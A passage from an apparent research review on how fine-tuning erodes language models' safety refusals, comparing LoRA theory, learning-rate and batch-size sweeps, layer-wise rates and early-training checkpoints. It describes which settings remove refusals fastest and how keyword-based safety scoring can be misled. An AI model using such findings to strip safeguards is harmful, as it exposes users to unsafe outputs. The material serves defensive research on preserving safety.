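Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why LoRA can add one behaviour without erasing another. They simplify the language model to a single matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. $W$ already performs an old task perfectly and is fine-tuned on a new one. The matrices $\Theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{new}}$ give the correct outputs for the old and new tasks.

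In the theory, the signals for the old and new tasks lie in non-overlapping sets of input directions. Inputs for the new task contain a strong signal of size $s$ in the new task's directions and weak noise of size $\sigma$ in all others, including the old task's. The correct answer depends only on the signal.

Full fine-tuning forgets the old task because of the noise. $W$ starts out equal to $\Theta_{\text{old}}$, so it turns noise in the old directions into small errors on the new task. Training removes these errors by shrinking the old part of $W$, and if it runs until the loss stops falling, none of the old part is left. The fine-tuned model then performs the new task perfectly, but its loss on the old task is at least $C$, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

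LoRA has only $r$ dimensions of change to spend. Learning the new signal reduces the loss more than suppressing the noise does, so LoRA spends its dimensions on the new task first. Suppose the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them. Any that remain, $\Delta = r - r_{\text{new}}$, go into erasing the old behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that, apart from a vanishing term,

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{old}})}, \qquad \text{intdim}(\Theta) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

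The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix, which give its strength in each of its main directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The intrinsic dimension, $\text{intdim}$, is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the matrix. It equals the number of directions if they all have equal strength, and is close to 1 if one dominates.

The bound holds because each spare dimension can erase at most one direction of the old matrix, and no direction holds more than $1/\text{intdim}$ of the matrix's total strength. With 10 spare dimensions, the old task loses at most about 8% of $C$ if the intrinsic dimension is 118.5 and at most 65% if it is 15.5, both values from the researchers' simulations. In the simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, no rank gave good results on both tasks.

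This fits the experiments on reasoning models if reasoning uses many directions and refusal only a few. To test the theory further, Xue and Mirzasoleiman added safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured how well it kept following instructions. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and the model was also much smaller than the others.

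Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against applying their results to the fine-tuning of a model that is already safe, and the formula shows why. The behaviour to preserve would then be refusal, which has few directions. They also prove a lower limit on the loss, $C \cdot \Delta / \text{rank}(\Theta_{\text{old}})$, again apart from a vanishing term. If refusal had rank 1, a single spare dimension would be enough to erase it. LoRA would protect refusals only when the new task used all of the adapter's rank, and a developer has no easy way to know when it does.

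Even this version of the theory assumes that the new task and the old behaviour use different inputs. That is doubtful for datasets such as Alpaca, where harmless instructions look much like harmful ones and training teaches the model to answer at once. The theory doesn't account for this conflict, so it can't explain why fine-tuning Llama on Alpaca broke its refusals, while fine-tuning it on school maths with the same rank-16 setup left them intact.

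The theorem on full fine-tuning also describes where training ends up if it never stops. Under plain gradient descent, the model learns the new task at a speed proportional to $s^2$, and the old matrix fades at a speed proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the signal $s$ is ten times the noise $\sigma$, the fading is 100 times slower than the learning. When the error on the new task has shrunk to 1% of its initial size, the old matrix has lost less than 5% of its strength. Under this theory, a full fine-tuning run that stops once it has learned the task can therefore keep nearly all of the old behaviour, although Adam rescales the gradients and could erase it faster.

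## Learning rate and batch size

A lower learning rate usually preserves more of a model's refusals, often with little effect on how well it learns the new task. Batch size also matters, largely because it determines how many updates a run makes. But tuning these settings often doesn't prevent all of the loss of safety training, and a model can become less resistant to harmful requests while its average score on its earlier abilities barely changes.

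### The sweeps on two Llama models

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly while varying three settings. Their default was a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, with eight examples on each of two processors. They measured attack success on AdvBench and usefulness on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers to instructions from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
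|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-8}$, $2 \times 10^{-7}$, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation steps | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced attack success at similar MT-Bench scores. The runs that learned more slowly trained for extra epochs to compensate. On Llama-2, attack success varied far more across learning rates than across batch sizes.

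Kim and colleagues then compared the default settings with the best ones they had found. They extended the comparison to Alpaca and to two other small chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3:

| Model | Data | AdvBench attack success, default | AdvBench attack success, tuned | Score on harmless prompts, default | Score on harmless prompts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
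| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 | Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.9% | 77.6% |

Hyperparameter tuning also improved safety under a second scoring method, in which GPT-4o rated Llama-2's answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. The average fell from 1.59 to 1.34 on Dolly and from 1.63 to 1.34 on Alpaca.

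### How much of the loss tuning removes

The AdvBench results largely support Kim and colleagues' view that poor hyperparameter settings, rather than an inherent trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. Tuning the hyperparameters removed between 56% and 79% of the loss in the four comparisons, assuming the aligned models complied with no AdvBench requests. If they complied with some, the loss was smaller to begin with, and tuning removed a larger share of it.

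But the tuned Qwen model still complied with about 69 of the 520 requests, and the tuned Phi model with about 95. Kim and colleagues don't list either model's attack success before fine-tuning, so how much of this compliance reflects a loss of safety training is unclear. The choice of model also mattered, as Qwen's attack success was four times Llama's with the same default settings and data.

Tuning also lowered the score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts by 5 to 9 points in all three models, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the aligned models also refuse some of these prompts, the tuned models may have kept more of their original caution, including the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Scores for the aligned models would show whether this is the case.

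The usefulness scores are too noisy to show whether tuning the hyperparameters makes the model less useful. Llama's MT-Bench score was higher with tuned hyperparameters than with the defaults after fine-tuning on Dolly (4.89 vs. 4.46), but lower after fine-tuning on Alpaca (4.67 vs. 4.98). Kim and colleagues also give the default Dolly model 4.46 in one table and 3.88 in another, with the same attack success in both, so differences of less than half a point mean little.

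Developers also can't copy the tuned settings, because the paper doesn't state them. It doesn't say how the researchers chose the tuned models either. If they picked the models with the lowest attack success on the same 520 requests, the reported improvement is partly luck, since the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

MT-Bench also can't show whether a model learns anything new at a gentle setting, because these chat models could already follow instructions. The lowest learning rate in the Llama-3.2-1B sweep was a thousandth of the default, so training at that rate may have barely changed the model. A better test would use a task that the model does badly before fine-tuning.

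### Similar task gains with different amounts of forgetting

Joshi and colleagues chose three such tasks for the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The 7B model started at 34% accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions, 41% on choosing the right software tool and its inputs, and 50% on US bar exam questions. The training sets for these tasks had 2,674, 4,046 and 1,501 examples, respectively.

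For the 7B model, they combined seven learning rates, from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Every run lasted two epochs, and they trained each of the 21 combinations with three seeds. They then tested nine earlier abilities:

- writing code
- following precise instructions (IFEval)
- factual accuracy (TruthfulQA)
- general knowledge (MMLU)
- common sense (HellaSwag)
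- working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande)
- mathematics (MATH)
- resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak)
- refusing harmful prompts (WildGuardTest)

Raising the learning rate improved performance on the new task up to a point, but it also increased forgetting. Near peak performance, several learning rates gave almost the same task score but very different amounts of forgetting. The 14B model behaved the same way, so the smaller model's limited capacity doesn't explain the result.

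The tool-use task gave the clearest contrast. Qwen2.5-7B reached 67.35% accuracy at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and batch size 64, and 66.32% at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and batch size 16. That is an average difference of one question on the 97-question test, but the model kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities with the lower learning rate and smaller batch size.

Most of that difference came from tests where the model writes its own answer. The harsher setting cut instruction following from 73% to 40% and code writing from 64% to 47%, while the gentler one left them at 70% and 61%. General knowledge, tested with multiple-choice questions, stayed between 70% and 72% throughout.

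Joshi and colleagues found similar contrasts with two Llama chat models that they trained on general knowledge questions or on following instructions:

| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Task gain | Change in earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
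| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | +24.6 | −3.9 |
| | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 128 | +26.3 | −20.8 |

All changes are in percentage points. On the knowledge task, the gentler setting was better in both respects. On the instruction task, it reduced the task gain by about four points for the 8B model and less than two for the 1B model.

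The last column is an average of six abilities for Qwen, none of them related to safety. For the Llama models, it is an average of five abilities, including both safety tests, so a 33-point fall could come mainly from mathematics or mainly from refusals.

### What happened to the two safety tests

Joshi and colleagues report separate safety scores for the Qwen models, at the settings they selected for the best balance of task gain and retention. These settings all used a batch size of 16. The researchers used the WildGuard judge to classify the answers and scored them against each dataset's labels. Higher scores are better, but they may not be pure refusal rates because both datasets also contain harmless prompts.

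Before fine-tuning, the 7B model scored 21.5% on WildJailbreak and 77.2% on WildGuardTest, and the 14B model scored 32.8% and 79.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Model | New task | Learning rate | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | Average of all nine abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | chemistry | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | −3.6 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| 7B | tool use | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | −3.9 | −3.5 | −2.8 |
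| 7B | bar exam | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | −10.9 | −12.0 | −9.9 |
| 14B | chemistry | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | −7.9 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| 14B | tool use | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | −6.2 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| 14B | bar exam | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | −17.7 | −6.4 | −5.3 |

Jailbreak resistance fell by more than the average in every row, and by at least three times as much in the 14B model. Training on bar-exam questions cut both models' WildJailbreak scores by about half. WildGuardTest scores fell less. Except after bar-exam training, they dropped by 1.7 to 3.5 points, and the smallest of these drops are within sampling error.

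The average score across nine abilities is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning the 14B model on chemistry lowered that average by 1.3 points, which a developer might reasonably call negligible, but the model lost a quarter of its WildJailbreak score.

Settings gentle enough to preserve a model's other abilities seem to limit how much it learns on some tasks, at least with ordinary supervised fine-tuning for two epochs. On the bar exam, the 7B model gained 23.3 points at the settings in the table. When Joshi and colleagues considered only settings that lowered the nine-ability average by three points or less, the largest gain was 7.3 points. The same limit did not reduce the best gain on tool use, which was still 28.5 points.

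### Results at other learning rates

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, also found that harmfulness depends on the learning rate. When they fine-tuned on harmless data at rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, harmfulness rose to a plateau. They suggest a conservative rate as a simple way to limit the damage. Because of the plateau, a comparison of two high rates can show no difference even when a much lower rate would have been safer.

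Taraghi and colleagues found that safety changed by similar amounts at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, a factor of 50 apart. This seems to contradict the other studies, but this experiment could have missed an effect for several reasons.

The analysis excluded 29 failed or incoherent models. The outright failures occurred mainly at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and dataset. Only 84 of the 264 original runs used the higher rate, so removing a few of them could change the comparison between rates. Excluding broken models makes sense for measuring the safety of usable ones, but the result then applies only to runs that worked, and a developer choosing a learning rate doesn't know in advance which runs those will be.

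The experiment also tested only parameter-efficient methods, and some of them may have barely changed the models at the lower rate. Its averages include Mistral, whose gains in safety could cancel out losses in other models. The finding is therefore weak evidence about full fine-tuning, where the other studies found that the learning rate mattered most.

### Counting updates

Kim and colleagues found that larger batches were safer. In the sweep by Joshi and colleagues, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the new task without causing more forgetting, as long as the learning rate was below the level where severe forgetting began. Accounting for the number of updates mostly resolves the apparent contradiction between these findings.

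One epoch on 14,400 examples, the size of the Dolly set that Kim and colleagues used, takes 900 updates at batch size 16 and 225 at batch size 64. Under Adam, the learning rate times the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far any weight can travel:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 (900 updates) | Batch size 64 (225 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.018 | 0.0045 |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.045 | 0.011 |

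At a fixed learning rate, the larger batch cuts the limit to a quarter, a bigger effect than lowering the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. In the batch-size sweep, a run with batches of 256 made about 56 updates per epoch. Five epochs come to 281 updates, less than a third of what the default run made in one epoch.

Gradient accumulation has the same effect. With 20 accumulation steps, a batch size of 16 becomes an effective batch size of 320, and an epoch has 45 updates. Kim and colleagues suggest that accumulation helps by smoothing the updates, which may be true, but their sweep can't separate this from the effect of making fewer updates.

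Joshi and colleagues started from the problem that, at a low learning rate, two epochs can be too short to learn the task. A small batch helps by giving the model more updates in that time. When the learning rate is too high, a large batch protects the model instead.

The limit in the table is crude. It assumes a constant learning rate, and a schedule that warms up and then decays to zero roughly halves the limit. A rare large gradient can move a weight by more than the learning rate in one update. The limit also doesn't account for which directions of movement matter for refusals.

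Most importantly, it assumes that every update pushes a weight the same way. If the direction were random each time, 900 updates would move a weight only about $\sqrt{900} = 30$ steps from its starting point. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per step, that is 0.0006 instead of 0.018. With 225 updates the distance would be 15 steps, or 0.0003, so the larger batch would halve the distance rather than quarter it.

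The contrasts from Joshi and colleagues show that the simple limit isn't enough to predict forgetting. In the tool-use runs, the gentler setting made 506 updates and the harsher one 126, which gives similar limits of 0.0051 and 0.0063, yet the two models differed by more than nine points in what they retained. In three of the four Llama contrasts, the gentler setting had a limit 1.6 times as high as the harsher one but still caused far less forgetting.

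The random-direction estimate, which grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates, fits better. In all five contrasts, it places the harsher setting 1.8 to 5 times as far from the starting weights. By this estimate, a developer who cuts the batch size from 64 to 16 would need to halve the learning rate to keep the distance about the same. This is only a rule of thumb, because the actual movement of the weights didn't separate severe forgetting from mild in the sweep by Joshi and colleagues. The size of individual steps may therefore matter in a way that total distance doesn't capture.

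### Why larger steps cause more forgetting

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter base models (two versions of OLMo, plus Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The learning rate stayed constant after a warm-up, so the shape of the schedule couldn't affect the comparison.

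When two runs had reached the same loss on the new data, the one with the higher learning rate scored lower on six tests of general ability. The extra forgetting therefore wasn't a result of learning more from that data.

The researchers then measured how much the models' internal representations had changed. For a given layer, they found the $k$ main directions in which the hidden states vary, $Q_{\text{base}}$ before fine-tuning and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ after, and calculated the average angle between the two sets:

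$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos\left(\sigma_i\left(Q_{\text{base}}\, Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product, which equals the cosine of the $i$-th angle. An MPA of zero means the main directions haven't turned. At equal loss, higher learning rates turned them further, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

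To see why, Rofin and colleagues measured loss and MPA at points between the weights before and after each of the first 100 updates of one OLMo model. MPA grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the starting weights. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so the second half of a large step rotated the representations about as much as the first half but reduced the loss less.

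A simple curve shows the size of the effect. Suppose a step of size $a$ lowers the loss by $ga - \tfrac{1}{2}ha^2$ and turns the representations by $ca$. The turning per unit of loss is then

$$\frac{c}{g - \tfrac{1}{2}ha}$$

This ratio is $c/g$ for a very small step and $2c/g$ for the step that just reaches the bottom of the curve, $a = g/h$. An even larger step overshoots and causes still more disturbance for the same reduction in loss. Many small steps can reach the same loss with less disturbance than a few large ones, which would explain how a run with more updates and a higher distance limit can forget less.

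The formula also shows why the same learning rate can harm one model but not another. The constant $h$ is the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, and raising $h$ has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues confirmed this by comparing checkpoints from one model's pretraining. The later checkpoints were sharper, and fine-tuning at the same learning rate turned their representations further.

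The researchers trace the increase in sharpness to pretraining schedules, which usually lower the learning rate toward the end. The developers of SmolLM3-3B held the rate constant for most of pretraining, and both sharpness and later forgetting jumped when it began to fall. The timing suggests that the falling rate caused both, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove this. Developers therefore shouldn't reuse one model's learning rate for another without testing it again.

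Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They taught small Qwen and Gemma models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to match products to shopping searches, both of which open models do badly. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ usually gave task scores close to those at much higher rates and preserved more of the models' skill in mathematics, coding and instruction following. They point out that many reports of severe forgetting used rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

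Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it, so forgetting appears as an increase in the length of the code for general text. If fine-tuning must shorten the code for the new data by a fixed amount $\Delta$, they prove, under certain assumptions, that the increase for general text is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

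where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. The first term doesn't contain $\lambda$, so even infinitely small steps don't guarantee that nothing is lost. The result is also only an upper limit, which means that it permits more forgetting with large steps but doesn't show that it must happen.

A second theorem concerns tokens to which the model gives a low probability, because these cause the largest changes. For a fixed tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of such tokens per example, so quadrupling $s$ halves the safe step. In the shopping experiment, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$ when the training answers contained only a label, but not when they also contained written reasoning.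 This fits the theorem, because a label has far fewer tokens that could have a low probability.

Lin and colleagues also report that with small learning rates, general ability still fell in some runs, and in others the task score remained noticeably lower than at a higher rate. The right learning rate also depends on the training method. At $10^{-6}$, full fine-tuning averaged 53% on the medical task across three models, but LoRA reached only 18%, so a developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA needs to choose the rate again.

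The papers behind both explanations tested general abilities, not refusals, and the first used base models, which had no refusals to lose. There is some evidence that chat models lose general ability in the same way. According to *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct forgot a great deal after one epoch of maths training at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ its average general score fell only from 66.9 to 64.2. Applying these findings to safety is reasonable given the sweeps on Llama-2, though the WildJailbreak losses suggest that safety can decline faster than other abilities at the same learning rate.

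### Different learning rates for different layers

A developer can also use a low learning rate only where it seems needed. *Towards Secure Tuning* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for Llama-2 and Vicuna models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

1. They took 200 harmful instructions from AdvBench and made a harmless version of each by changing as few words as possible.
2. With half of these pairs, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions by the model's final hidden state. On the other half it was right at least 97.5% of the time.
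3. They damaged one part of the model at a time by setting half of the rows or columns of a weight matrix to zero, and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy fell.
4. They searched the second half of the layers for a set of matrices that they could damage together without affecting the classifier.
5. During fine-tuning, they gave this robust set the standard learning rate and all other matrices a smaller one.

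Early layers were more sensitive than late ones. The query and key matrices, which determine what each position in the text attends to, were also more sensitive than the others. The effects of damaging individual matrices didn't simply add up. In Llama-2-7B, damaging one type of attention matrix in either of the first two layers had little effect, but damaging it in both had a large one. The method therefore searches for a whole set of matrices instead of testing them one by one.

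After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the layer-wise learning rates lowered attack success by an average of 37.91% and the harmfulness score by 1.45 points on a five-point scale, compared with standard fine-tuning. After training on a set of newly defined mathematical operators, the reductions were 11.48% and 0.40 points. Du and colleagues report that usefulness and mathematical skill were comparable to those under standard fine-tuning.

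The choice of layers may not be the main reason for these large improvements. Most of the model trained at a lower rate than usual, which should preserve refusals regardless of which layers are slowed. A researcher could isolate the effect of the choice of layers by comparing the method with two baselines, one that uses a single lower rate for all layers and reaches the same task score, and one that assigns the same two rates to randomly chosen matrices.

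The classifier is also an indirect guide, because a fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful instructions internally while it answers them. Erasing half of a matrix disturbs a model very differently from the small, coordinated changes of training. The method lets the later layers change the most, and those are the layers where Guo and colleagues found the clearest signs of lost refusals. Those signs could originate in earlier layers, since each layer works on the output of the one before. If so, slowing training in the early layers would be the right choice, but the experiments so far don't establish where the damage begins.

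## Training length and repeated fine-tuning

Stopping fine-tuning early usually protects refusals less than one might expect, because much of the loss of refusals happens within the first few dozen updates. In some experiments, longer training even lowered the rate of harmful answers again, although it isn't clear that the refusals came back.

### A scaling law for forgetting

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* was an early attempt to relate forgetting to training length. Kalajdzievski (2024), who was pessimistic about early stopping, trained LoRA adapters on all the linear layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, at six ranks from 8 to 256. Each run made 260 updates with 32 new examples per update, about 8,300 in all. The training data was either OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or the text of 100 news articles from September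 2023, after Meta had trained the model.

Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on Wikipedia text. It is high when the fine-tuned model gives a low probability to the words the original would have predicted. Ordinary test scores do not always show such changes. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

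Forgetting $L_f$ rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data, $L_{ft}$, fell:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so lowering the new loss by 0.1 came with about 0.17 and 0.11 more forgetting, respectively. Across all ranks and checkpoints, the line explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97% for the news articles.

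Kalajdzievski also expressed forgetting in terms of the number of trained parameters $P$ and the number of updates $N$. With the constants grouped together, the formula is

$$L_f(P, N) = S - C\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

where every letter except $P$ and $N$ is a constant fitted to the data. This is a shifted power law, with $S$ as the shift. As $P$ or $N$ grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises toward $S$. The rise is steepest at the start, and each further update adds less than the one before.

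Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters can avoid forgetting. Forgetting increased linearly as fine-tuning loss fell, which suggests that a run that stops sooner forgets less only because it has learned less.

Kalajdzievski tested the effect on refusals by reading the models' answers to 50 AdvBench requests, using the rank-8 adapters, which had forgotten the least. The original model refused 32 requests, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything that the original had answered. For the news model, eight changes, all from refusal to answer, would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

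The sample is large enough to show a loss, but the size of the loss is doubtful. The original model failed to refuse 18 of 50 requests here, whereas keyword matching found no unsafe answers from the same model on all of AdvBench in the 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues. An unusual prompt format or a stricter reading of the answers could explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also found almost no loss of refusals after fully fine-tuning this model on ORCA, a collection similar to OpenOrca.

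The formula doesn't predict refusals. Training on news reduced science accuracy more than training on OpenOrca did, but OpenOrca weakened refusals more, so a law fitted to Wikipedia text can't replace a safety test. Kalajdzievski also left out the first 50 updates as a warm-up period, but refusals later turned out to weaken fastest during those updates.

Later results contradict the broader claim that forgetting is unavoidable. Kalajdzievski varied the rank and the number of updates within one training recipe. When Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same loss on the new data, those trained with higher learning rates had forgotten more, so that loss does not determine forgetting by itself. There were signs of this in Kalajdzievski's own checks, where the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and very different numbers of parameters. With a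 fixed recipe, however, stopping sooner still reduces forgetting mainly by reducing learning.

### How early refusals weaken

In their 138-model study, Cao and colleagues tested 40 LoRA runs, one seed per configuration, after 25, 50 and 100 of their 200 updates. Refusals had weakened in 22 of these runs by the end of training. For those 22, the table shows the median rise in harmful compliance and the median retention of the frozen harmfulness probe at the last template token. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates up to that point as a share of the sum over the whole run, calculated roughly from the learning rate schedule.

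| Updates | Examples seen | Rise in harmful compliance | Probe retention | Share of total learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | +9 points | 0.50 | 22% |
| 50 | 400 | +18 points | 0.46 | 45% |
| 100 | 800 | +20 points | 0.46 | 81% |
| 200 | 1,600 | +22 points | 0.45 | 100% |

The schedule caused some of this early damage by making the largest updates near the beginning. But after 50 updates, the runs had used less than half of their total learning rate, and harmful compliance had already made about four fifths of its final rise. In the 18 runs that kept their refusals, the median rise was zero at every checkpoint.

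Stopping halfway would therefore have saved about 2 points, and stopping after 25 updates about 13. A 25-update run is useful only if the model has learned enough by then, which Cao and colleagues did not measure.

The probe changed before the behaviour did. After 25 updates (200 examples), 15 of the 22 runs had made less than half of their final rise in compliance, but in the typical run the probe had already lost most of what it would lose. In seven of the eight models, the probe already retained less in every run that ended with weakened refusals than in any run that kept its refusals. A developer comparing several datasets on one model could use this to abandon the worst runs after 200 examples, although the result rests on a single seed.

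Cao and colleagues saved no checkpoints during full fine-tuning, but other evidence suggests that full fine-tuning can act just as fast. Guo and colleagues needed only 25 updates of full fine-tuning to remove most of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. Hawkins and colleagues trained small models for one epoch in their main experiments and repeated some runs with three or five. The additional epochs rarely changed harmful compliance in English much, which suggests that for models such as Gemma-3-1B most of the damage occurred in the first epoch.

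Joshi and colleagues saw the same early loss in other abilities. When they trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use with harsh settings, its chemistry ability began to decline early in the tool-use stage. They conclude that overtraining is not the main problem and that fewer epochs alone would not prevent catastrophic forgetting.

The usual early-stopping rule, which is to stop training when the loss on the new task no longer improves, doesn't help protect refusals. Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in this loss between training runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Developers who want early stopping to protect refusals have to test refusals within the first epoch.

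### Lower harmfulness after more epochs

In several experiments, harmfulness fell as training continued. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly for up to ten epochs. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, attack success stayed high throughout. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, they report that it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with similar or better usefulness. They suggest that the lower rate lets the model settle in a more stable region. It is not entirely clear from their wording whether the additional epochs account for the whole fall.

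Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their LoRA models after each of five epochs. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined, while task accuracy kept improving. Both eight-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started, and only Llama-3.2-1B ended more harmful on average.

The next table covers the two tasks with written-out reasoning, where single-letter answers are not a problem. It compares each aligned model with its most accurate fine-tuned checkpoint, which usually came from the last epoch.

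| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | maths | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | science | 26.1% | 55.4% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | science | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | maths | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | science | 29.5% | 75.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
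| Qwen3-8B | maths | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | science | 23.7% | 77.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

Except for Qwen3-4B, which started out much more harmful than the rest, no model's harmfulness changed by more than two points, even though all of them learned a lot. Stopping at the first or second epoch would have given lower accuracy and, generally, higher harmfulness.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results are compatible with the early losses that Cao and colleagues measured, because the two studies covered different stages of training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 12,750 Alpaca examples in batches of 16, so their first checkpoint came after about 800 updates, four times the length of a whole run in the 138-model study. Harmful compliance could rise within 50 updates, stay high for several hundred and fall over the next few thousand. No single experiment has tracked a run closely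 enough to show all three phases.

In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a third epoch also did little harm. At low learning rates, it slightly improved chemistry scores over two epochs and hardly changed what the model retained. But the scores were still lower than those from two epochs at higher rates, so longer training only partly substitutes for a higher learning rate.

### Returning refusals or poorer answers

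Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that the cause of the recovery is unclear. The models may have become worse at giving any kind of help, rather than recovering their safety training. When Hawkins and colleagues tested models in the language of the fine-tuning data, more epochs often reduced harmful compliance, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B, and they suspect that declining ability was the cause. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, its compliance rose while its harmfulness fell, so it was evidently not returning to its refusals.

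However, incoherent text cannot explain every case. Kim and colleagues used keyword matching, so gibberish would have raised their attack success rate, just as the single-letter answers tended to raise harmfulness in the other study. A fluent answer with little useful content is a better explanation, since a guard model may not flag it as dangerous. Kim and colleagues' list of safe phrases also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a model that learned to add a warning before helping would look safer under keyword matching.

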